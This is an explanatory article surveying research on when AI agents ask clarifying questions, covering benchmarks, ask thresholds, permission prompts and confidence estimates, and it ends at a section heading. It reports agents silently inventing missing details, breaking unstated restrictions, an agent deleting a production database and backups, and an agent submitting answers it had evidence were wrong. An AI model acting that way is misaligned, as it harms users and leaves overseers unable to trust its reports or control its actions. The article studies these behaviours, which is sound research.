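# Configurable thresholds for when AI agents ask clarifying questions

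## What an agent can do when an instruction is incomplete

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. People instruct agents in ordinary language and often leave things out, either because a detail seems obvious or because they don't know it matters. The agent can then ask a clarifying question about what the user wants, or proceed without asking. Agents differ in how readily they ask, and users differ in how often they want to be asked. An eagerness setting is a control, expressed in words, levels or numbers, that lets a user or an operator (the business that deploys the agent) make the agent readier to proceed or readier to ask.

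*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives "Send the report to the team" as an example of an instruction with missing context. The instruction omits which team should receive the report and whether to send it by e-mail or chat. Suppose the user works with two teams, finance and product.

The agent could ask the user which one they mean. The answer resolves the ambiguity, but the question interrupts the user, and the agent has to wait if the user is away.

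An agent can also look the answer up. If it has to send a report and the last six all went to finance, this one probably should too, and a question would waste the user's time. Software work has many details that an agent can look up this way. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents shortened bug reports and separated information about how the program should behave from the locations of the files to change, which an agent can find by reading the code. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, got file locations from the user and then searched the code for them anyway, so asking saved no work. But searching can't find a preference that the user never wrote down, and it can use many more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). When *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the context of a task vague or left it out, agents used about 67,000 more tokens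 per run than on the complete version, an increase of over 60%, and still succeeded far less often.

An agent can also cover several interpretations of an instruction at once. Here it could send the report to both teams, which is fine unless the report contains confidential information such as salaries. A written answer that covers several interpretations may say too little about the one the user meant. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the literature and write long reports. One question concerned the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. After the researchers replaced the species name with "a fungus", the agent wrote about two different kinds of fungal structure, and its score against the criteria for the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

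The agent can also pick a reading and tell the user what it assumed, as in, "I sent it to finance, since they had the last one." Wen and colleagues sorted responses to incomplete research questions by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or carried on with no sign of having noticed the gap. Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers with no sign of awareness in three of four comparisons. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the gaps that agents overlooked may have been mild ones where a plausible reading was easy to infer. A stated assumption clearly doesn't repair the answer, but it does give the user a chance to catch the mistake, although in the finance example the e-mail has already been sent by then.

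Finally, the agent can make a silent guess, proceeding on an assumption without telling the user. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user knew only slightly. The instruction didn't specify the level of access, and the agent shared the notes with the default setting, "Full Access".

When an agent guesses silently, the user can't easily tell whether it noticed that information was missing. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed tasks and found both cases. Some agents never detected a problem, while others recognised one and then invented the missing information. An eagerness setting can change how an agent responds to a problem it has detected, but it can't do much if the agent hasn't detected one.

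### Ambiguity and underspecification

An instruction is ambiguous when it has several valid readings, and underspecified when it lacks information the agent needs to do the task as the user intends. According to Pu and colleagues, each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but possibly complete answer, while an agent can't complete an underspecified request until it gets the missing information.

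Papers define "underspecification" differently. Huang and colleagues use it as the general term and divide it into ambiguity and missingness. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of the request together with its context. For example, "Send the report to the team" is underspecified if the user has two teams but complete if the user has one. This definition seems the most useful for agents with tools, because looking something up adds to the context and can make an underspecified request complete.

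Whether information is ambiguous or missing affects whether agents notice that they should ask. Huang and colleagues took 48 complete tasks and rewrote each one so that its goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, the complete instruction was to count lines, the ambiguous version was to produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal included the input file's name but no deliverable. Agents succeeded on 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal.

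Missing information looks worse, but nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as having failed. Huang and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This reversed the order, with 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones. Agents seem to have asked more when the goal was absent and guessed more when it was vague. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether may have let them see that something was missing.

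Missing constraints are a harder case because they leave no visible gap in the instruction to ask about, which limits how much clarifying questions can help. When Huang and colleagues gave agents instructions without the restrictions on what they could do or access, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a restriction. It's debatable whether an agent should be faulted for breaking a rule that nobody stated.

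### Why long tasks make a wrong assumption expensive

In a chat, the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. But agents increasingly carry out what Pu and colleagues call long-horizon workflows, tasks of dozens to hundreds of successive actions during which a human is available but burdensome to consult. Later steps build on the early assumption, and the user may see nothing until the end. Wen and colleagues describe a reader who learns only after reading a long report that the question was incomplete. The reader then has to work out what went wrong and rewrite the request, and the agent has to repeat the searches.

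Some actions also cannot be undone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that maintain live software systems, using 69 kinds of task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and varying only the wording of the instructions. Among runs in which the agent acted, it touched a wrong object in 9.6% of those where the instruction fully identified the target, and in 75.1% of those where the instruction used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". The researchers had switched off all requests for approval, so these rates do not describe ordinary supervised use.

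More worryingly, the size of the possible damage hardly affected whether the agents acted. Ji and colleagues worded half of the instructions so that a mistake would stay contained, and the other half so that it would spread through a shared or production system. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs in the contained case and 64.0% in the dangerous one. Similar behavior was reported at the company PocketOS in 2026, when an agent working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, deleted the production database and its backups.

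Stopping to ask a question can also waste more of the user's time when the task is long. Pu and colleagues list the drawbacks of asking as the interruption to the person, the delay while the workflow waits, and the loss of trust when questions become excessive. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the median stretch of work between stops in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026. A user who leaves for 45 minutes and returns to find that the agent stopped with a question in the second minute has lost most of that time. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how these drawbacks compare with the expected benefit of the answer, a calculation covered in its own section below.

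### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the user to approve a specific action that the agent has already chosen. It's easy to confuse with a clarifying question because the agent stops and waits for a human in both cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several recent shirts in the order history and asks a clarifying question, because it doesn't know which one the user wants to return. Later it finds that the price of the new shirt has gone up. It now has only one way forward, so it asks the user to approve or reject the purchase.

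In its documentation for developers who build on Claude, Anthropic also distinguishes a request for permission to delete files from a question about which database to use for a new project, though both pause the program through the same mechanism.

However, products offer more control over when an agent asks for permission than over when it asks for clarification. Claude Code has a range of permission modes, which Anthropic describes as setting the actions that Claude can take without asking first. The strictest stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable approval option, with values that include "on-request" and "never". Neither control sets how unsure the agent must be about the user's wishes before it asks a question, and many products have no separate control for that. Reducing permission prompts can also reduce clarifying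 questions. For example, Claude Code's auto mode removes routine permission prompts and also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who wants the agent to edit files freely but check which team should get the report needs fewer permission prompts and more clarifying questions.

Permission prompts are a weak substitute for clarifying questions. A user who sees "Send report.pdf to finance?" might notice that finance is the wrong team, but the prompt shows the action without the assumption behind it. Ji and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were surely correct, but users who approve out of habit can easily miss an occasional plausible mistake.

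Anthropic examined a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work in Claude Code. When Claude stopped, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time and to get approval before an action 11% of the time. In another 35% of stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which often amounts to a clarifying question. Claude classified the stops, and Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary.

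### The ask threshold and its two errors

The ask threshold is the level of doubt, or of expected benefit from an answer, at which an agent asks instead of proceeding. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a report should go to finance and a 40% chance that it should go to product. Sending it to finance then has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the agent asks if its threshold is a 25% chance of error and sends the report if its threshold is 50%. An eagerness setting changes this threshold or has an equivalent effect.

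Moving the threshold trades one error for another. An agent with a low threshold asks the user questions whose answers it doesn't need, already has or could look up. Raising the threshold removes those questions, but the agent then sends some reports to the wrong team without asking. The agent can reduce both errors together only by getting better at judging its own doubt.

Pu and colleagues used a language model to review the trials in which agents asked something. It flagged excessive questions in 38% of these trials for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and too little clarification in 21% and 31%, respectively. Moving the threshold would not fix GPT-5.2, which often made both errors, even though the contrast between the models looks like a difference in threshold. Chen and colleagues also found errors in both directions on failed tasks, where agents asked anywhere from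 three questions too few to four too many.

An agent that proceeds without asking can still state its assumption. It can do this at any threshold, so even when the threshold is high, the user can learn what the agent assumed.

### How experiments withhold information

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from experiments in which researchers take a task that agents can do, remove a piece of information from the instruction, and give that piece to a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, for example, ran coding agents on full bug reports, on shortened reports with nobody to ask, and on shortened reports with a simulated user who had the full report. The improvement from adding the user measures how much the answers helped. Agents still do worse than with the full report when they fail to ask for the missing information or fail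 to use it.

Removing information from an instruction can accidentally produce a different task with nothing missing, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task and discarded such cases.

The simulated user needs limits as well, or it will volunteer the solution. Chen and colleagues gave theirs a short list of questions and answers for each task. It answers what is on the list and replies to anything else with a phrase such as "Please decide it yourself". When they checked 312 of its responses by hand, 4 were incorrect. They also confirmed that the withheld facts mattered. An agent running GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user refused to reveal anything, and 78.1% when the agent had all the facts from the start. This kind of simulated user replies promptly however many questions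 it gets, so a success score alone does not reflect the time and patience that questions would take from a real user.

Scores also depend on how researchers count repeated attempts. A common measure is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. This measure favors guessing. An agent that picks between finance and product at random is right half the time, but it has a chance of 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of being right at least once in three attempts, and only a 12.5% chance of being right every time. Huang and colleagues report both measures, and agents can rank differently on each. Across their incomplete tasks, agents running in the Codex software solved an average of 36.1% at least once, compared with 28.1% for a rival program called NullClaw. On all three attempts, Codex solved 9.7% and NullClaw solved 12.1%.

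## Measuring how often agents ask without any setting

An eagerness setting changes an agent's default behavior. Describing that default requires measuring both how often the agent asks when it lacks something it needs and how often it asks when it lacks nothing. A single ask rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that asks on the half of its tasks that need clarification and one that asks on a random half.

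### Telling incomplete instructions from complete ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how often agents ask questions when a task lacks detail and when it is fully described. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, including code snippets and error messages. Each agent then received either a full report or a summary, chosen at random, with a note that it could ask questions if anything was unclear. Ideally, an agent would ask about every summary and none of the full reports.

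| Model | Asked about a summary | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked about full reports slightly more often than about summaries, so its questions did not depend on whether information was missing. Making such an agent ask more often would only add needless questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents that asking was critical to success, Llama asked about more than 90% of both kinds of report, and Qwen still never asked. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about summaries more often than before (82%) and about full reports less often (3%).

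These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns. The summaries also contained fewer code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem than bug reports that real users had left incomplete. That should have made the missing information easier to notice, which makes the poor results more worrying.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

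An agent can see immediately that a bug report is only two lines long, but it may not discover until it opens a database that there are seven rating columns and no indication of which one the user means. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested the second situation with 300 tasks. Half were programming problems from the SWE-Bench Pro collection, and half were questions that required writing a database query.

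Trained annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of these, necessary information was missing, as in a question about "quick pit stops" with no time limit for "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a request for northern Californian schools that named southern ones. Most blockers became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the question.

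Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, which gave the missing information if a question targeted one of the blockers and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". When checked against human labels, the simulated user failed to recognize about 9% of valid questions, which would lower the agents' scores slightly.

Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of its questions that were relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolved. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

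Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. Here it is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, so an agent could get a respectable score by flooding the user with questions.

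Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is a choice about how much interruptions matter. A user who hates interruptions would give precision more weight, and one leaving an agent alone overnight would probably care more about recall. Looking at the two numbers separately is more useful for an eagerness setting.

In the table below, "solved" means that the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

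| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 19% | 87% | 5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.7 | 38% | 23% | 29% | 86% | 17% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 47% | 60% | 53% | 89% | 34% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 91% | 38% |
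| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 69% | 26% | 36% | 72% | 3% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.8 | 61% | 31% | 38% | 64% | 2% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 57% | 38% | 42% | 88% | 7% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 28% | 36% | 28% | 69% | 12% |

The very low success rates partly reflect the number of blockers, since an agent that misses a third of them will fail most tasks that contain several. If an agent has a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers independently, it resolves all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴) and has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That equals Claude's result on the database tasks, but the match is partly luck because the blockers in a task probably aren't independent.

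Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without detecting that information was missing. For example, when a question concerned mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Letting the models ask questions barely changed this, because they rarely detected a need to. Gemini detected missing information more often in the database tasks, but its questions were broad, so it needed 6.6 per task to reach about the same recall as Claude.

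Claude explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes wrote that it was stuck before submitting an answer anyway. The evidence for this last pattern is thin. When Claude had no way to ask, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong in 45% of its 20 "alignment" failures on the database tasks. When it could ask, the figure was 40% of 20 runs, compared with 35% of 34 runs for GPT-5.3-Codex.

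Agents that search the web also ask too little. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step research questions, mostly in Chinese, in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. They made one to three steps of each question ambiguous, for instance by rewriting a description so that it fitted several people or several versions of a product. The average question had 2.2 ambiguities. When given no hint that anything might be unclear, the 11 models asked between 0.07 (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) clarifying questions per task. Doubao also had the highest accuracy, at 43%, but it reached 71% on questions without the ambiguities.

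The models were better at noticing false statements in a question than at noticing when a description fitted several people or things. A false statement conflicts with the search results, but an agent can find a plausible match for an ambiguous description and carry on. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that agents seem to guess more when a goal is vague than when it is absent.

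### Asking after a hint that something is missing

Pu and colleagues reported much higher ask rates in LHAW, especially for GPT-5.2. In their method, a language model first splits a complete instruction into small pieces of information and scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how badly the task would go with a wrong value) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right one). A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file, which the agent can't guess, might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

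The researchers then deleted one or two pieces of information and ran agents on each resulting variant several times. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the attempts end differently and at least one succeeds, and benign if they all succeed. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. Agents can complete the benign variants, about a quarter of the set, without the deleted information, so asking for it in those cases is usually unnecessary. This makes LHAW a better test of over-asking than a benchmark where every task needs a question.

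The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question. The tool-use tasks involve choosing among many connected services, and the office tasks take place in a simulated software company.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
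| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The rates Pu and colleagues measured aren't really default rates, because they added a note to the agents' instructions saying that the task might be missing critical information, that the agent should ask the user for any missing details, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Gemini 3 Flash still asked nothing in the programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked almost everywhere, only modestly more often on the tasks that needed it. In a separate comparison on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts on outcome-critical variants and 58% on benign ones.

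GPT models thus look too eager to ask in LHAW and too reluctant in HiL-Bench. The company Scale AI released both benchmarks within a few months of each other, and both use programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so the source of the tasks can't explain the difference.

The note to the agents probably explains much of it. In HiL-Bench, agents could ask questions and decided for themselves when to do so. Tao and colleagues tested a similar hint, reminding search agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Across the ten models with usable results, this roughly doubled the number of questions, from 0.55 to 1.05 per task.

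A similar number of questions can look excessive in one benchmark and inadequate in another, depending on how much information is missing. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt on LHAW's tool-use tasks, where one or two pieces of information were missing. GPT-5.4 Pro asked the same number per database task in HiL-Bench, where about four were missing. Claude models asked more when more was missing, from about 0.8 questions per attempt for Opus 4.5 on the tool-use tasks to 4.5 for Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

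LHAW and HiL-Bench also used different models. LHAW used GPT-5.2, while HiL-Bench used GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Between versions, OpenAI may have changed how readily its models ask questions. Neither team ran the same model on both benchmarks with the same instructions, so it isn't possible to separate the three explanations. A finding that GPT models ask too much or too little may not hold for a new version in a different product.

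### How much the answers helped

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question a simulated user about the summarized bug reports. All six models solved significantly more problems than they did without a user, with a relative improvement of up to 74%, but none solved as many as with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their success rate with the full reports, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama reached 54%.

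Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, but they got nearly the same amount of information. Claude usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama asked 2.6 questions on average, many of them too general to be useful, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. An eagerness setting that changes only the number of questions won't fix problems like overly general questions or ones the user can't answer.

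Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain in success rate by the number of questions it asked. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 attempts and its success rate rose by 32 percentage points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. Claude was the better choice on these tasks because it achieved the same gain with fewer interruptions.

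The programming tasks reversed this result. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from its questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. Gain per question is also unreliable when an agent asks very little. The highest value in LHAW, 0.24, was for Gemini 3 Pro on the office tasks, where it gained 4.8 points, or about four of the 85 variants. Most users would presumably prefer an agent that solves more tasks to one that gains slightly more per question but asks few.

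Search agents did much better when they asked the user. On a common set of 146 ambiguous steps, the agents that Tao and colleagues tested passed 93% of the steps where they searched first and then asked. They passed 57% when they guessed right away and 52% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. These results suggest that more searching didn't make up for a missing answer from the user. They don't establish that extra searching does harm, because the agents chose their own approach and may have searched more on steps they found difficult. One of the nine models also did slightly better after searching.

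### Newer models and the software around them

The most recent of these experiments, from October 2026, gives no sign that the problem has gone away on its own in newer models. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

On incomplete tasks, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses (Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw) and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. Ask rates varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). The choice of harness therefore already affects how readily an agent asks, even though it isn't labeled as a setting. A developer who tests an eagerness setting in one harness can't assume that the same level will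 produce the same number of questions in another.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those in LHAW because Huang and colleagues counted requests for permission as well as clarifying questions, stopped each run after five minutes, and left the agents' questions unanswered. The low rates are still striking because all of these tasks had something unclear or missing.

Agents were particularly unlikely to ask about restrictions on what they could do. When the instruction left out these restrictions, agents obeyed them in 4.7% of runs. Huang and colleagues gave agents credit for their questions, as they did for missing goals, but this raised the figure only to 9.4%.

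### Asking and interrupting in real use

In real coding sessions, unlike in all of these experiments, a person can step in without being asked. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A sensible agent would do roughly the same, since complex tasks tend to leave more undecided. But this doesn't show that Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before acting, may have affected the result.

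Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without approval in over 40% of their sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give a rough idea of how often it should have asked but didn't. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. If that share applies to users of all experience levels, such interruptions occur in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. The true rate of missed questions could be lower, because some corrections had nothing to do with missing information, or higher, because users don't interrupt over assumptions they haven't noticed.

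*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, gives a less favorable account. It collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs, with about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code. Users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the researchers concluded that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification.

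The two conclusions are compatible. If users interrupt about one turn in twenty, an agent could ask more often than that and still finish the great majority of its turns without a question. SWE-chat also covers several other agents, and its volunteers were early adopters working on public projects. Counting only interruptions understates how often users correct an agent, because in another 45.7% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Baumann and colleagues didn't determine how many of those messages a clarifying question would have prevented.

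### Whether the benchmarks overstate the problem

The fall from around 90% to between 5% and 38% on HiL-Bench's database tasks is partly due to how Elfeki and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if the models they used for screening solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. They also rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or by guessing a common default, such as retrying a failed request three times. Everyday instructions are full of gaps that agents can fill in those ways, so an agent that never asked might do well on many ordinary requests even though it would fail nearly every task in HiL-Bench.

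Users may also leave details out because they plan to settle them later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 coding sessions, which found that developers rarely specify tasks upfront and instead refine their requests as they go. Someone working this way may prefer to react to a first attempt. A question at the start could force them to make a decision that they would find easier after seeing one.

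LHAW gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. On its programming tasks, the models solved an average of 91% of the original versions and 73% when the researchers deleted information and gave them nobody to ask. That loss is far smaller than the one in HiL-Bench. It doesn't show the everyday loss either, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of outcome-critical, divergent and benign variants themselves. Before they made that selection for the office tasks, 146 of 233 candidates were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign. Those numbers probably also exaggerate how often missing information makes an agent fail, since the method favored important details and agents often failed the office tasks even with complete instructions.

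The objection therefore weakens any claim about how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. It does less to weaken the finding that agents are bad at judging when to ask. Llama's failure to tell a full bug report from a summary doesn't depend on how hard the bug was, and neither does GPT-5.2's tendency to ask on benign tasks. Experiments can measure this judgment more cleanly by including matched tasks where the agent should act without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this for both missing and ambiguous details.

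The harm from poor judgment depends largely on whether someone is watching. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50, even though users had pushed back or interrupted in half of all turns. The developers in those sessions could correct a bad guess with another message. Agents in HiL-Bench had no user who would step in unprompted, so the benchmark is a poor guide to supervised coding but more realistic for long tasks that a user starts and then leaves.

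## Estimating whether something is missing

An agent needs some measure of its uncertainty to apply an ask threshold. The earlier example assumed a 60% chance that the report should go to finance, but language models don't produce such a figure by default. A developer has to get one, for instance by prompting the model to rate its confidence or by comparing several of its attempts at the same task.

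### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

Models often recognize that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 flagged 15%. When answering the same questions, the models asked a clarifying question in only 0.2% to 4.9% of their responses.

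Part of this gap probably comes from the prompts, since one asked for an answer and the other for a judgment. These figures also overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, because the models raised many false alarms. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two best, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. An agent that asked for clarification whenever it judged a request ambiguous would do so for many clear requests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

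Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judgment task, the passages lowered the share of questions GPT-4o flagged to 62% of the ambiguous ones and 36% of the clear ones. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. That would be a problem for agents, which usually read files or web pages before they act. For example, an agent that finds a finance mailing list may stop considering that the user meant a different team.

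A model can also notice that a request is unclear without knowing what to ask. When models correctly flagged a question as unclear, they identified its scope as the problem much less often than human annotators did. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be about a continent or a single battle. An agent told to "clean up the project" could similarly ask which project the user means when it's actually unclear whether to clean all of it or one folder.

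### A separate check for gaps

If models detect more gaps when judging is their only task, a developer can use a separate model call for it. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which a trained classifier first decides whether a request is clear, and a second model writes a clarifying question only if it isn't. The classifier reads the request before any work begins, so it can't detect gaps that appear later, as most did in HiL-Bench.

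In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to check for missing information during the task. While a main agent explores and edits the code, this "intent agent" reads the history of the work and looks for missing details that the user should supply. They tested this design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete versions of the bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
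|---|---|
| Incomplete report, nobody to ask | 54.8% |
| One agent codes and checks for gaps | 61.2% |
| A separate agent checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| One agent has to ask before starting | 70.4% |
| Full report | 70.8% |

The separate check recovered nearly all of the loss. Requiring the agent to ask questions worked just as well, but in that version Edwards and Schuster told the agent that the report was incomplete. In ordinary use nobody can tell the agent this, and an agent that has to ask every time would also ask about complete requests.

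The agents with the separate check asked less on easy tasks. They asked on 68.8% of tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for Codex users that reports more of the paper's figures. They solved 76.9% of the tasks where they didn't ask. The version with nobody to ask solved 77.6% of the same tasks, so questions probably wouldn't have helped much there. These figures imply that success rose from about 44% to 66% on the tasks where the agents did ask.

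This is good evidence that the agents saved their questions for tasks that needed them. But all of the reports were incomplete, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents would avoid asking when nothing was missing. How often they asked also depended on the model. With Kimi K2.6, the same design solved the same 69.4% of tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of all tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task, which a user would find far more annoying.

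### Stated confidence

An adjustable threshold needs a score rather than the yes-or-no answer that a separate check gives. The simplest way to get one is to have the agent write a number between 0 and 1 with each action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that this is often the only practical option. It takes no extra model calls and works with commercial models whose internals developers can't inspect.

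Where developers can see the probability that a model gives to each token, they can use that instead. *UA-ChatDev* (2026) presents a team of software-writing agents that calculates a score from these probabilities and compares it with a threshold calibrated for each phase of the work. If the score shows too much uncertainty, the system looks up outside information instead of asking the user. That makes sense when the agent lacks information about how a programming library works, but it can't find out from library documentation which team should get a report.

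An agent's stated confidence tends to be too high. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its actual success rate on five sets of tasks, using three prompts. Confidence exceeded success in every comparison, with an average gap between 0.24 and 0.66. For example, an agent that states 90% confidence and succeeds half the time has a gap of 0.40. Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking, because an agent may do worse when it states 70% than when it states 90%. But a developer who sets the threshold at 80% shouldn't expect the agent to be right in 80% of the cases where it proceeds.

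Long tasks add another difficulty, because the agent produces a number at every step and the developer has to combine them. One common method multiplies the numbers and adjusts for how many there are. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores, the combined score mostly reflected the length of the run, and failed runs were longer. A successful run had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a failed one, but using random numbers instead gave 92%. Such a score would also come too late for clarifying questions, since the agent needs to ask before it has taken 40 unsuccessful steps.

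### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

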